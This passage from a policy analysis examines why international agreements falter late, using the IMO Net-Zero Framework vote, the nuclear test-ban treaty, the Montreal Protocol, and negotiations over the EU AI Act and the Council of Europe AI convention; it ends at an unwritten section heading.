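The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. China, India and Kenya, which had backed the framework in April, voted for delay, as did Panama, according to S&P Global. Greece, Cyprus, Japan and South Korea, which had also backed it, abstained. The adjournment also held up unrelated measures, including new limits on air pollution from ships in the North Atlantic (Seas At Risk).

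Changes of mind explain only part of the result. CIMAC (2025), an association of engine makers, counted 103 countries taking part in the April vote and 127 in October, so some votes on both sides came from countries that had not taken part in April. The margin was also thin, and the motion would have failed if five of its 57 supporters had voted the other way.

### Why delay was easier than refusal

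Abstentions do not count, so 54 of the 106 votes cast were enough to adjourn. Adoption requires two-thirds, which would have been 71 of 106, so 36 votes against would have defeated the framework. The opponents chose to postpone it even though, on these figures, postponing took 18 more votes than rejecting it.

The adoption vote would also have been open to fewer countries than the adjournment vote. Under Article 16 of the *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships* (MARPOL, 1973), only parties bound by Annex VI may vote on amendments to that annex. According to the IMO, there were 108 such parties in April 2025, so at least 19 of the 127 countries that took part in the adjournment vote could not have voted on adoption. If all 108 parties had voted, 37 votes against would have defeated the framework, or 31 if abstentions had cut the number voting to 90.

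Whatever the exact number of votes needed to block the framework, its opponents could not be sure of getting them. Only 16 countries had voted no in April, and many of the 57 that wanted a delay might not have voted against the framework itself. A government that rejects a text it approved six months earlier has to explain why, but it can ask for more time without explaining much. Voting for a delay also let governments avoid choosing openly between Washington and the European Union.

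The order of the votes also helped the Saudi motion. Its supporters risked little, because if it failed they could still vote against adoption an hour later. Passing it would deny the framework's supporters any vote on adoption.

Some supporters may have been relieved by the adjournment, since it left the framework approved but not adopted, whereas an outright defeat might have ended it. Atchison (2025), in *IMO*, reported that by the end of the week neither side could count on winning a vote on adoption. If only the 49 countries that opposed the adjournment had voted in favour, 25 votes against would have blocked adoption. Brazil objected that adjourning amounted to "saying no to the measures", because governments would have to revise every date in the text (Kuehne+Nagel's *IMO to delay Net-Zero Framework vote for one year*).

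### When silence counts as consent

The United States and Saudi Arabia also tried to change how the framework would take effect if its supporters won. Amendments to MARPOL's annexes normally take effect by tacit acceptance. Parties have at least ten months after adoption to object, and if too few do, the amendment enters into force six months later for all except those that have opted out. The committee used this procedure for a rule on recording ships' fuel consumption, which counted as accepted on 1 September 2017 and took effect the following March.

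Article 16 also lets the committee choose explicit acceptance when it adopts an amendment. The amendment then can't take effect until two-thirds of the parties, which together account for at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, have notified the IMO that they accept it. For 108 parties, the two procedures compare as follows.

| | Tacit acceptance | Explicit acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Parties that must act | 36 must object to stop the amendment | 72 must accept to bring it into force |
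| Fleets that matter | Objectors with half of world tonnage can also stop it | Those accepting must have half of world tonnage |
| A party that does nothing | Helps the amendment | Holds it up |
| Time limit | Set at adoption, at least ten months | None |

Roughly a third of the parties can block an amendment under either procedure, but under explicit acceptance they can do it by staying silent. This would have made American pressure more effective. A frightened government could have helped block the amendment by not submitting its acceptance, and blamed the delay on a slow parliament. Since shipowners register much of the world fleet in a few countries, such as Panama and Liberia, a handful of governments could also have blocked it by keeping the accepting countries' share of the fleet below half.

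The drafting group left both procedures in the text as options. The committee was due to choose between them just before voting on adoption, according to Lloyd's List, but it adjourned before doing so.

### How a year's delay became a new text

After the vote, many observers expected the same text to come back in a year. The Mærsk Mc-Kinney Møller Center for Zero Carbon Shipping wrote in *Countdown* that governments could renegotiate the substance but probably would not, because MARPOL requires proposed amendments to circulate for six months before the committee considers them. In spring 2026, 59 states accepted the framework as the basis for further work, including five that had voted for delay. A rival proposal from Argentina and others, with no carbon price or fund, drew support from 24 states (*The IMO pendulum swings back towards the Net Zero Framework*). Schuler (2026) reported in *IMO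 Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* that the framework was still largely intact as late as September.

But supporters of the Net-Zero Framework (NZF) were still short of two-thirds, and the United States still opposed it. A draft State Department cable that E&E News obtained proposed to "end consideration of the NZF" before any new discussion. A working group in November 2026 ended without an agreed text, although most of the states that spoke still preferred the 2025 design (Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026)).

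The IMO had set aside Friday 4 December to reconvene the adjourned extraordinary session and vote on the amendments. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reported that on the Monday before, the IMO extended the committee's regular meeting to cover that day. The regular meeting could not adopt the amendments, because the IMO had circulated them for adoption at the extraordinary session. On 4 December it approved an outline for a new text instead.

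| | Framework approved in April 2025 | Outline of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Two from the start, with figures for 2028 to 2035 | One that later splits into two, with no figures and no date for the split |
| Price | $100 or $380 a tonne | Unresolved |
| Ships that miss a target | Buy remedial or surplus units | May also invest in projects to cut shipping emissions |
| Entry into force | 2027 | 2029 |
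| First year of compliance | 2028 | 2030 |

The investment option came from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. The outline allows "investments with returns", which Carbon Brief notes could let a company make money from missing its target. A delegate told Carbon Brief that shipping companies would probably choose the most profitable projects, leaving small island states among the last to benefit.

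The IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, had called the framework "very much alive" after the 2025 adjournment. He later said that talks in April 2027 would concentrate on the new text (Gao), and the original is now only technically under consideration.

Postponing the vote did not have to reopen the targets. In October 2025 governments expected to change little except the dates, and the six-month rule discouraged larger changes as long as they planned to vote in 2026. Once they accepted that adoption would slip into 2027, there was enough time under the rule to circulate a different text. Opponents could then ask for new targets and a new way to comply, while ships continued to pay nothing under the framework.

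The new text may also lose the support of Pacific island states, which had already given up the levy they wanted. Tonga fears that the remaining differences "will prove insurmountable" at the next meeting, and Tuvalu's foreign minister says his country may pursue the issue elsewhere, for example at the International Court of Justice.

Dominguez defended the decision not to force a vote. Governments still have to agree on guidelines, certify fuels and set up checks, and he said that a decision made at the expense of unity could complicate that work. He has a point, because the countries where ships are registered would verify the ships' reports, and some of them might have just lost the vote. But putting off a vote for the sake of unity helps whichever side is content to wait, and the opponents hadn't insisted on unity when they won the adjournment by eight votes. The better reason to avoid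 a vote was that the supporters would probably have lost it. After the spring session, observers estimated that supporters made up slightly more than half of the voting countries, according to Eco-Business' *Global green shipping deal still on course, say advocates*.

### The case against the framework

The American objection to the cost had some basis. The October statement cited estimates that shipping costs would rise by "as much as 10% or more" (Townhall, 2025). Researchers at UCL, who favour strong rules, estimated that transport costs for world trade could rise by about 5 per cent in 2028 and at least 20 per cent by 2035. Most retail prices would rise much less. If shipping makes up 5 per cent of a product's price, a 20 per cent increase in shipping costs adds 1 per cent to the price.

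Islands that import most of their food have more to fear. Dominica's ambassador, Benoit Bardouille, supported cleaner shipping but worried about inflation. He and Papua New Guinea's delegate, Pawa Limu, both wanted to know how the fund would share its money. Tristan Smith, who leads the UCL research, called such worries "very legitimate". The framework specified the charges in dollars but left compensation to unfinished guidelines, so these governments would have been voting without knowing how much compensation they would receive.

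A study for the IMO by the UN's trade and development agency had found that every option would raise shipping costs and do some damage to the world economy, though it did not count the benefits of slowing climate change. The damage was smallest with a levy of $150–300 a tonne whose proceeds went partly to the poorest countries and small islands. Negotiators had dropped the levy to win over countries that said it would hurt developing economies.

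By November 2026 several delegations were also making a legal objection, that compulsory payments fall outside Annex VI, which deals with air pollution from ships. Article 16 requires an amendment to "relate to the substance" of its annex. Supporters can answer that a ship would pay only for exceeding an emissions limit, which is a normal way to enforce a pollution rule, but they would find it harder to argue that spending the money on food security is part of controlling air pollution. Ship & Bunker described the objection as a new obstacle. The payments had been in the text since April 2025, so if the objection really was new, it looks more like a way to block the framework than a late discovery.

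### Threats or doubts

Just after the October vote, UCL's researchers said countries' changed positions were evidence that American threats had worked (India Shipping News' *Adoption of the IMO NZF delayed*). A week later, they still called American and Saudi pressure central, but found the full explanation "difficult to decompose" (*Post-mortem on IMO's Net Zero Framework discussions*, 2025).

The timing supports coercion as the explanation. The targets and prices did not change between April and October, so governments were not reacting to new ones. But the threats became much more specific. In April the United States had warned vaguely of reciprocal measures, and 63 countries still voted yes. By October it had listed penalties for seafarers, ships and officials, and delegates described the pressure on their governments.

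But some governments would probably have switched even without threats, because the October vote had higher stakes. The April vote only sent the text on to the next stage, while adoption in October would have started the process that made it binding. A government with doubts could approve the framework in April with little risk and raise its objections six months later.

Several of the countries that switched also had their own reasons. China was answering American tariffs with tariffs in 2025, so it is unlikely to have been intimidated, and it had originally proposed a credit system without a separate carbon price. Greece has a large shipping industry, and several major Greek companies had turned against the text in the weeks before the session (Herbert Engineering's *MEPC ES2 Meeting Brief*). Greece may have abstained more because of its shipowners than because of American pressure.

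What these countries did afterwards does not show whether they had been threatened or had wanted better terms. In talks in April 2026, 16 of the states that had abstained or voted for delay took an active part in discussing the fund or the rewards for clean fuels, according to UCL figures in Sea and Job. That suggests they did not object to a carbon price as such, but a threatened government could also help with technical details and avoid a recorded vote. The same problem applies to the five states that returned to the framework that spring, when the committee was not voting on adoption. A better test would compare countries that had similar worries about costs but depended to different degrees on American trade, aid and ports.

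Threats probably decided the vote on the Saudi motion to adjourn, since they needed to sway only five countries and American officials had pressed many more. They are a weaker explanation for the failure to adopt the framework. Without them the motion might well have failed, but adoption would still have required two-thirds of the votes, and some of the governments voting were worried about food prices and about a fund with no rules.

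## Treaty rules meant to survive a defection

Negotiators who expect some states to refuse can plan for it in the treaty. They can choose how many ratifications the treaty needs to take effect, restrict trade with outsiders, let willing governments start early, leave the hardest duties to a later agreement, or make withdrawal easy. The treaty banning nuclear tests shows how much damage a badly chosen ratification threshold can do.

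### The 44 states that must ratify the test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions, civilian or military. Governments began negotiating it in 1994 in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body that decides by consensus. Russia, China and Britain did not want to give up testing unless India, Pakistan and Israel did too. All three of those holdouts could build nuclear weapons and had stayed out of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits such weapons to five states. Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains that negotiators included them without singling them out by listing the 44 members of the conference that had nuclear power or research reactors. The treaty takes effect 180 days after all 44 have ratified it.

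India objected to the list, which it saw as pressure to join, and to the lack of a deadline for the nuclear powers to disarm. In August 1996 it blocked consensus in Geneva. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. The vote got around India's veto over adoption, but the supporters had kept the text unchanged, with India on the list, so the treaty could not enter into force without a country that had already refused to sign. Some governments may have expected India to give way under pressure. But a government in no hurry to be bound could also vote for the ban and count on India to delay it.

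President Clinton signed the test ban treaty on 24 September 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later. Jesse Helms, who had held up the chemical weapons treaty, kept the test ban in his committee for two years. When Democrats demanded a vote in the autumn of 1999, Republican leaders offered one within days, and the Democrats accepted before they had secured enough support. Sixty-two senators then asked to postpone the vote, but a few Republicans refused. On 13 October the treaty received 48 of the 67 votes it needed, with 51 against. Opponents doubted that monitors could detect very small explosions and that American weapons would stay reliable without tests. This was an involuntary defection, since Clinton wanted the treaty. Unlike the chemical weapons treaty, the test ban had no set date for taking effect, so rejecting it brought no immediate penalty.

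Russia ratified the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 2000 and revoked its ratification in November 2023, citing the American failure to ratify, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. It remains a signatory and has said it would resume testing if the United States did. The treaty was not in force, so Russia's parliament and president could revoke the ratification within weeks. If it had been in force, Russia would have had to give six months' notice of withdrawal and explain which "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests, a rule quoted in *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (Peace and Health Blog, 2026).

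By July 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, according to the CTBTO (2026), the organisation preparing for it to take effect. Nine of the 44 required states have still not ratified it. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed it, while India, North Korea and Pakistan have not. Newsday reports that Robert Floyd, who runs the organisation, wants China, Russia and the United States to ratify together. None of the three would then have to go first, but the treaty would still need the other six. The United States said in 2025 that it was not pursuing ratification.

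The monitoring system works even though the treaty is not in force. Signatories pay about $130 million a year for a preparatory commission, which runs more than 90 per cent of the 337 planned facilities. The working facilities pick up shock waves, underwater and low-frequency sound, and radioactive particles. They detected all six North Korean tests, and signatories get the first results within hours. Countries have tested nuclear weapons on only ten occasions since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 tests in the previous five decades. The treaty is not the only reason for the decline, because the main nuclear powers had declared their own moratoria in the 1990s. The system's funding is insecure. In August 2026 the European Union complained of a frozen budget and asked countries in arrears to pay, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure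 mounts on inspections* (2026).

But inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force. In February 2026 the United States alleged that China had secretly tested a weapon at its Lop Nor site on 22 June 2020. The monitoring network had recorded two very small seismic events that day, twelve seconds apart. Both were well below the equivalent of 500 tonnes of TNT, the smallest explosion the network can confidently identify. China denied the charge, and the organisation could not pursue it without inspections (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026, *Nuclear Testing*).

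A looser threshold would not have solved that problem. If the treaty had needed 65 ratifications from any countries, as the chemical weapons treaty did, it would have entered into force in the early 2000s. But inspectors could have entered only member countries, so they could not have entered China, which has not ratified. The main gains would have been the right to inspect members and a slower exit for Russia.

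### When a threat to give up is not credible

A demanding threshold is meant to stop free riding, in which a state enjoys a treaty's benefits without sharing its burdens. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Scott Barrett (1994) found that treaties with no outside authority to enforce them can achieve little when many states share a problem.

A simple example in the spirit of his model shows why. Ten identical states can each cut their pollution at a cost of 10, and each cut benefits every state by 3. A state that cuts alone loses 7. If all ten cut, each gains 20. When only some join a treaty to cut, the results are as follows.

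| Members | Net gain for each member | Gain for each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 7 | 11 | 21 |
| 8 | 14 | 24 |
| 10 | 20 | (none outside) |

At least four states must act together to gain anything. Suppose the treaty needs eight ratifications and gets them. Each member nets 14, but one that leaves gets 21. The other seven could leave the deserter with nothing by abandoning the treaty, but they can't credibly threaten to do so because they would still net 11 each by continuing. The same reasoning applies to each further departure until four members remain. If one of those four left, the other three would lose by continuing, so all four stay. Their treaty produces a total gain of 80 for the ten states, compared with 200 if everyone cut.

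A threshold does more good before the treaty starts. When seven states have ratified, the eighth gets 14 by joining and nothing by refusing, provided that the seven will not go ahead without it. But the seven could write a new treaty with a threshold of seven and gain 11 each. If the eighth state expects them to do that, it will wait. Barrett argues more generally in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that states can and often do renegotiate, so they cannot easily commit to a punishment that would also hurt them. He also finds that cooperation is often hardest when it would bring the largest gains, because stopping free riders then takes harsher penalties, which are less credible.

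A threshold of all ten would leave no room for free riders. McEvoy's *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* describes an experiment in which players could set a minimum membership for a deal. The rule worked very well when the best result required everyone to take part. When a smaller group was enough, players often blocked deals that would have made them money, possibly because they thought it unfair that others could benefit without paying.

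All ten states in the example want the treaty, though each would prefer the others to pay for it. But India preferred no test ban to the one on offer, so making the treaty depend on its consent gave it no reason to join.

### Restricting trade with outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 penalized countries that stayed outside it by restricting trade with them. It limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which manufacturers then used in refrigerators, foam and electronics. The original trade rules, reproduced in UNEP's *Article 4*, required members to ban imports of these chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty's start. Members then had to list products containing the chemicals and ban those imports too. They could exempt a non-member that met the treaty's limits and reported its data, so a country could avoid the penalty without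 joining.

A similar rule would change the ten-state example. Suppose an outsider loses 1 for each member that stops trading with it. With eight members, an outsider's gain falls from 24 to 16, so it would do better to join and net 17. With only four members, an outsider still gets 8 and would net 5 by joining, so it stays out. The restriction therefore attracts new members only after enough states have joined, and a threshold can help by delaying the treaty's start until they have. To take effect, the Montreal Protocol needed ratification by 11 states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption.

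Trade bans also hurt the countries that impose them, so outsiders might doubt that members will carry them out. Barrett thinks the ozone treaty's threat was credible because of "trade leakage". If members had cut production while outsiders kept exporting, members would have lost business and the ozone layer would have gained little, so members had their own reasons to close their markets.

The trade rules were not the only reason every UN member eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. In 1990 rich countries agreed to create a fund to pay for developing countries' costs, and China and India joined the protocol over the next two years. Barrett argues that the payments also made the trade threat fair to countries that had less interest in protecting the ozone layer. The clearest use of the threat came in the 1990s, after Russia said it would miss its targets. Other members hinted that they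 would restrict its trade, and Barrett believes the hint worked. However, Russia also received foreign money to close its CFC plants, so the effect of the threat can't be separated from the effect of the payments in this case either.

DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, also changed sides. It had resisted regulation for years, but in 1986 it backed international limits, and in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe argue in *There's money in the air* that it was pursuing profit, under pressure from the discovery of the ozone hole and the threat of regulation at home. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and international rules would create a market for more expensive substitutes. DuPont dominated the CFC market, worth $2.7 billion a year, and was considered the leader in developing replacements, although those for the main uses were at least five years away, according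 to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. The company then urged all nations to ratify faster (*Du Pont's position on CFCs*).

The trade rules gave DuPont a reason to want the treaty to succeed, since they would keep cheap CFCs made in countries outside the treaty out of its main markets. But DuPont first changed its position before anyone had written the rules, so they cannot have caused that change. Industry might have put up much more resistance to a treaty on a product with no profitable substitute, with or without a trade ban.

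The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions would be hard to copy for climate change. Customs officers can check whether a refrigerator contains CFCs, but making almost anything releases greenhouse gases, and Barrett considered it virtually impossible to work out the emissions behind every traded product. Even the protocol's members never banned goods that were made with CFCs but didn't contain them. Barrett also thought the restrictions might break world trade rules, though no country had complained about them.

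### Starting before ratification

Governments can also apply a treaty provisionally, before it enters into force. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states agree. A state can normally stop by telling the others that it does not intend to become a party.

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade survived this way for 47 years. Governments had meant it as a stopgap until they could set up an International Trade Organization. In 1950 President Truman gave up trying to get that organisation's charter through Congress, and the other countries did not go ahead without the United States. But governments had been applying the tariff agreement provisionally since 1948, and it remained the basis of world trade rules until the WTO replaced it in 1995.

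The tariff agreement lasted because governments kept wanting it. Provisional application does not protect a treaty from a party determined to veto it. The European Parliament ended the first SWIFT agreement ten days after it began to apply. The United States became a provisional member of the seabed authority in 1994 but lost that status in 1998 because the Senate had not acted.

Applying a treaty before ratifying it can also be expensive. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors, in 1994 and applied it provisionally until 2009 but never ratified it. In 2014 arbitrators ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos for breaking the treaty. A cautious finance ministry might now advise against applying any treaty before the legislature has voted. The test ban's preparatory commission avoids this problem by letting signatories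 pay for monitoring and share the data before they accept the treaty's full obligations.

### Agreeing in stages

When governments cannot agree on specific duties, they can start with a framework convention, which sets a general aim and a schedule of meetings. They then add the duties in protocols, which states join separately. The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer required little beyond research and cooperation, and the Montreal Protocol followed two years later. The Kyoto Protocol was likewise added to the 1992 climate convention. The United States rejected Kyoto but remained in the convention, so it could keep attending the meetings and later help write the Paris Agreement.

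*The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles* (Spilker and Koubi, 2016) gives some reason to expect that protocols will attract fewer members. Spilker and Koubi tracked about 160 countries' decisions on 220 environmental treaties between 1950 and 2000. They called a treaty "hard" if it had at least two of three features: measurable targets, monitoring or enforcement, and a way to settle disputes. In any given year, the odds that a country would ratify a hard treaty were about 24 per cent lower than for other treaties.

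A framework convention's large membership doesn't show how many governments would accept real limits. Fearon's theory predicts this, because a government loses little by endorsing a text that cannot be enforced. Adding limits later through protocols also fails if one member can block them, as Russia and the United States blocked talks on a binding protocol for autonomous weapons.

### Making it easier to leave

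Exit clauses make it easier for states to leave a treaty, but they can also persuade cautious governments to join. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos argues that states accept an uncertain agreement more readily if they can later leave or renegotiate it. According to Spilker and Koubi's summary of her work, flexible terms were the main reason some risk-averse states joined treaties.

One of her examples is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted it to last indefinitely, but countries such as West Germany and Italy did not want to give up nuclear weapons forever under an untested system, so the negotiators settled on an initial term of 25 years. In Fearon's theory, a shorter commitment gives each government less reason to hold out for better terms. When the treaty came up for renewal in 1995, its members extended it indefinitely, in a package that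 included a commitment to finish the test ban by 1996, as Mukhatzhanova and Alvira recount. The fixed term gave countries without nuclear weapons some leverage over those that had them, but it would have given the same leverage to a government that wanted an unrelated concession.

The obvious danger of an exit clause is that the country the others most want to restrain will use it. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Requiring a long wait before a country can leave gives the other members more time to respond, and the Paris Agreement's wait kept the United States in for most of Trump's first term. But a longer wait also makes the exit clause less reassuring to governments deciding whether to join.

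### A study of 128 arms control agreements

*Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that a treaty's design has much effect on whether governments ratify it. The researchers, who worked on the study at a two-day research event in April 2026, used a database of 128 arms control agreements kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. For each agreement they measured the "ratification gap", the share of signatories that had not ratified. They then checked whether the gap was linked to the number of verification mechanisms, the presence of procedures for compliance and disputes, or whether the agreement had more than two parties.

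Andersson Sundén and colleagues found no statistically significant link with any of these. If anything, agreements with more verification had slightly smaller gaps, which counts against the common fear that strict inspections scare signatories away. They conclude that domestic politics probably matters most, but they base this on earlier research and individual cases because their own data covered only the agreements' design.

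The finding has little bearing on the rules discussed so far, because the team did not test thresholds, trade restrictions, provisional application or exit clauses. The ratification gap is also a poor measure of late collapse. The Arms Trade Treaty had a gap of 25 per cent in the data, or about 17 per cent on the team's newer figures, and it has been in force since 2014. Only 9 of the test ban's 188 signatories have not ratified, a gap of about 5 per cent, yet the treaty has still not entered into force after thirty years. The measure gives the United States the same weight as any small signatory and leaves out India, Pakistan and North Korea because they never signed. It cannot cover the biological weapons protocol, which never opened for signature. The Iran nuclear deal has a gap of 100 per cent, although its negotiators never intended it to be ratified.

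The sample of 128 agreements may be too small to reveal a moderate effect, especially as an agreement between two signatories can only have a gap of zero, half or all. Counting verification mechanisms is also crude, because a yearly declaration counts as much as a surprise inspection. *Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026), by another team at the same event, attempts a better measure by scoring 31 agreements on six features, including how much inspectors may see, how independent they are and whether inspections happen automatically.

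Other researchers have found that design does matter, with some features slowing ratification and others speeding it up. Onderco and Vignoli (2025), in *Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties*, studied how long states took to ratify such treaties between 1976 and 2020. States were slower to join treaties that imposed strong obligations, but faster to join those that had precise rules or delegated more authority, for example to an international body. A study that does not separate these features could easily find no effect.

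Spilker and Koubi, by contrast, found that precise targets and monitoring deterred states from ratifying environmental treaties. The difference may be due to what the treaties cover. Spilker and Koubi expect their result to apply less where members can punish a violation by responding in kind, as they can with weapons. A government also has more to gain from inspecting a rival's missiles than from inspecting its wildlife reserves.

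Their data partly support Andersson Sundén and colleagues' argument about domestic politics. The odds of ratification were about a third lower in countries where the legislature must approve treaties by more than a simple majority. Requiring only a simple majority made no clear difference. The odds were about 70 per cent higher for treaties that offered developing countries assistance with money and expertise, much as the ozone fund did.

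None of this research shows that a well-chosen threshold would make a reluctant government ratify. The treaty texts do show that the threshold determines whether that government's refusal stops everyone else. The Arms Trade Treaty needed ratification by any 50 states and took effect without Russia or the United States, whereas the test ban cannot take effect without both. But negotiators require more ratifications when they think a partial treaty would be useless or dangerous, so treaties on the hardest subjects tend to have the strictest thresholds. For example, Russia and China might have refused to sign a test ban that could take effect without India.

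Andersson Sundén and colleagues are cautious about applying their result to AI. Companies, unlike armies, can move to countries with looser rules, so strict inspections might deter governments from joining an AI agreement even if they do not deter governments from joining arms control agreements. Barrett's account of the ozone treaty suggests a partial answer, since members that fear losing business to non-members also have a reason to restrict trade with them.

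## Late refusals and dilutions in AI negotiations

Governments have not yet written a treaty limiting frontier AI. They have produced a European law, a human rights treaty, a summit declaration and some informal understandings between the United States and China. The law and the human rights treaty both ran into disputes over whether to bind the companies that build AI.

### Three governments against the AI Act

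The EU's AI Act is a law, so it applies in all 27 member countries without ratification. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the first version mainly regulated particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the European Parliament asked for binding rules on the general-purpose models behind chatbots like it. By late October 2023, negotiators for the Parliament and the national governments had broadly agreed on an outline, with light duties for all such models and stricter ones for the most powerful.

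On 10 November, French, German and Italian officials objected to any binding rules for the models themselves, and the Parliament's negotiators ended the meeting early. The three governments then circulated a paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation". Developers would publish information about their models and follow codes of conduct, but would at first face no penalties for failing to do so. The law would still regulate what people used the models for.

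Two young companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, had argued for the same approach. Three researchers had founded Mistral in Paris that April, and its advisers and shareholders included Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until 2022. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, announced about $500 million in funding a few days before the November meeting. France therefore gained a company to protect after the negotiations had begun, which fits the explanation that what governments stood to lose became concrete late. The effect of the lobbying is harder to judge, since all three governments already wanted European competitors to the American developers.

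France, Germany and Italy could not block the law by themselves. EU governments approve most laws by a weighted majority, and a minority can block one only if it includes at least four governments representing more than 35 per cent of the EU's population. The three have about 47 per cent of the population but were one government short. The Parliament had a veto, and its negotiators insisted on binding rules. Both sides had reason to finish before the European elections in June 2024.

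Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after three days of talks. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, summarise its training data and have a policy for obeying copyright law. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also test for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Less powerful open-source models are exempt from some of the duties. The law kept the codes that the three governments had wanted, as a way for companies to show that they comply.

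President Macron criticised the deal on the EU's AI Act within days, but all 27 member governments approved it in February 2024. Three weeks later Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which embarrassed those who had defended Mistral as Europe's independent alternative to the American companies.

The law came into force in August 2024, and the duties for general-purpose models began a year later. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the parts not yet in effect. The Commission refused. But in November it proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, saying that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The companies had a fair point about the standards, but the proposal also shows that opponents who fail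 to change a law's text can still ask for a delay.

### A treaty that lets governments choose

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is a treaty that requires governments to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. The United States, Canada and Japan took part in the negotiations without a vote.

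American negotiators wanted the treaty to cover only public bodies, unless a government announced that it would apply the treaty to companies as well. Treaties more often let governments opt out, through reservations. Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (2023), which reported the proposal that June, pointed out that an opt-in system would spare governments the embarrassment of publicly opting out.

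The draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published in December still contained three rival versions of the article on scope. The talks stalled at a meeting in January 2024. The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies, while the EU would accept only a right to opt out of covering them, according to the law firm Akin's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). The United States could not vote the text down, but CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* explains that the treaty would have had less power and reach without its signature.

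The compromise appears in Article 3 of the Council of Europe (2024) treaty. Every party must address the risks from private companies' AI, either by applying the treaty's main chapters to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it can change that declaration at any time.

Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, thought the treaty's opt-in nature made it "not especially legally binding", according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights*. This slightly understates what Article 3 requires, because a government that rejects the main chapters must still take appropriate measures on companies and report on them within two years. But the treaty does not define an appropriate measure, so a government could probably meet the requirement with laws it already had.

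Other provisions also became weaker between the December draft and the final text.

| Subject | Draft of December 2023 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Three options, one covering them fully | Each government chooses how to address them |
| Bans on some uses of AI | Governments must create a way to impose them (in brackets) | Governments must "assess the need" for them |
| Whistleblowers | A duty to protect them (in brackets) | No such article |
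| Health and the environment | A duty to preserve health, with the environment in brackets | A mention in the preamble |

The final text also exempts national defence, activities that protect national security, and most research on systems not yet available for use. Much of the training and testing of a new frontier model would therefore fall outside it, unless the testing could interfere with human rights.

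This was dilution but not a late collapse in the strict sense, because governments had never settled the central question of scope and the American position had been known since at least June 2023. The American conduct fits hold-up better, because the United States stated its terms, got most of them and signed the treaty the day it opened for signature, 5 September 2024.

The United States has not ratified the treaty. In *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty*, Lamont (March 2024) found it hard to imagine the Senate approving any major new human rights treaty. The Europeans had therefore weakened the text to keep a country that might never join. The concession was not wasted, because they did get the signatures of Canada, Japan and Britain, which had taken the same side as the United States.

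The AI Act and the convention show that a government can have more influence over a treaty it can refuse to join than over a law that will bind it regardless. France, Germany and Italy had votes on the AI Act but still had to accept binding rules, because the law would apply to them even if they were outvoted. The United States had no vote on the convention, but it had leverage because it could stay out and the other governments wanted it to join.

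The Council of Europe's AI convention will enter into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three of the Council's members, have ratified it (Eunews). Of its 21 signatories, only the EU has ratified it, in May 2026, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The European Parliament had approved this by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

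The EU can count toward the five ratifications the treaty needs, but not toward the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because it is not a member. None of its 27 governments has signed separately. Fifteen other members have signed, from Britain and Ukraine to Andorra and San Marino, and any three of them plus one more signatory would be enough alongside the EU. No single state can keep the treaty out of force, but it could also take effect without any country that has a leading AI company. The chemical weapons treaty took more than four years to enter into force, so a two-year wait is not unusual, and it is too early to call this delay open-ended.

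Governments are already using their freedom to choose how the treaty covers private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the main chapters to them, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU will apply the chapters through its AI Act, so a delay to that law also delays part of what the EU has promised under the treaty.

### Two refusals in Paris

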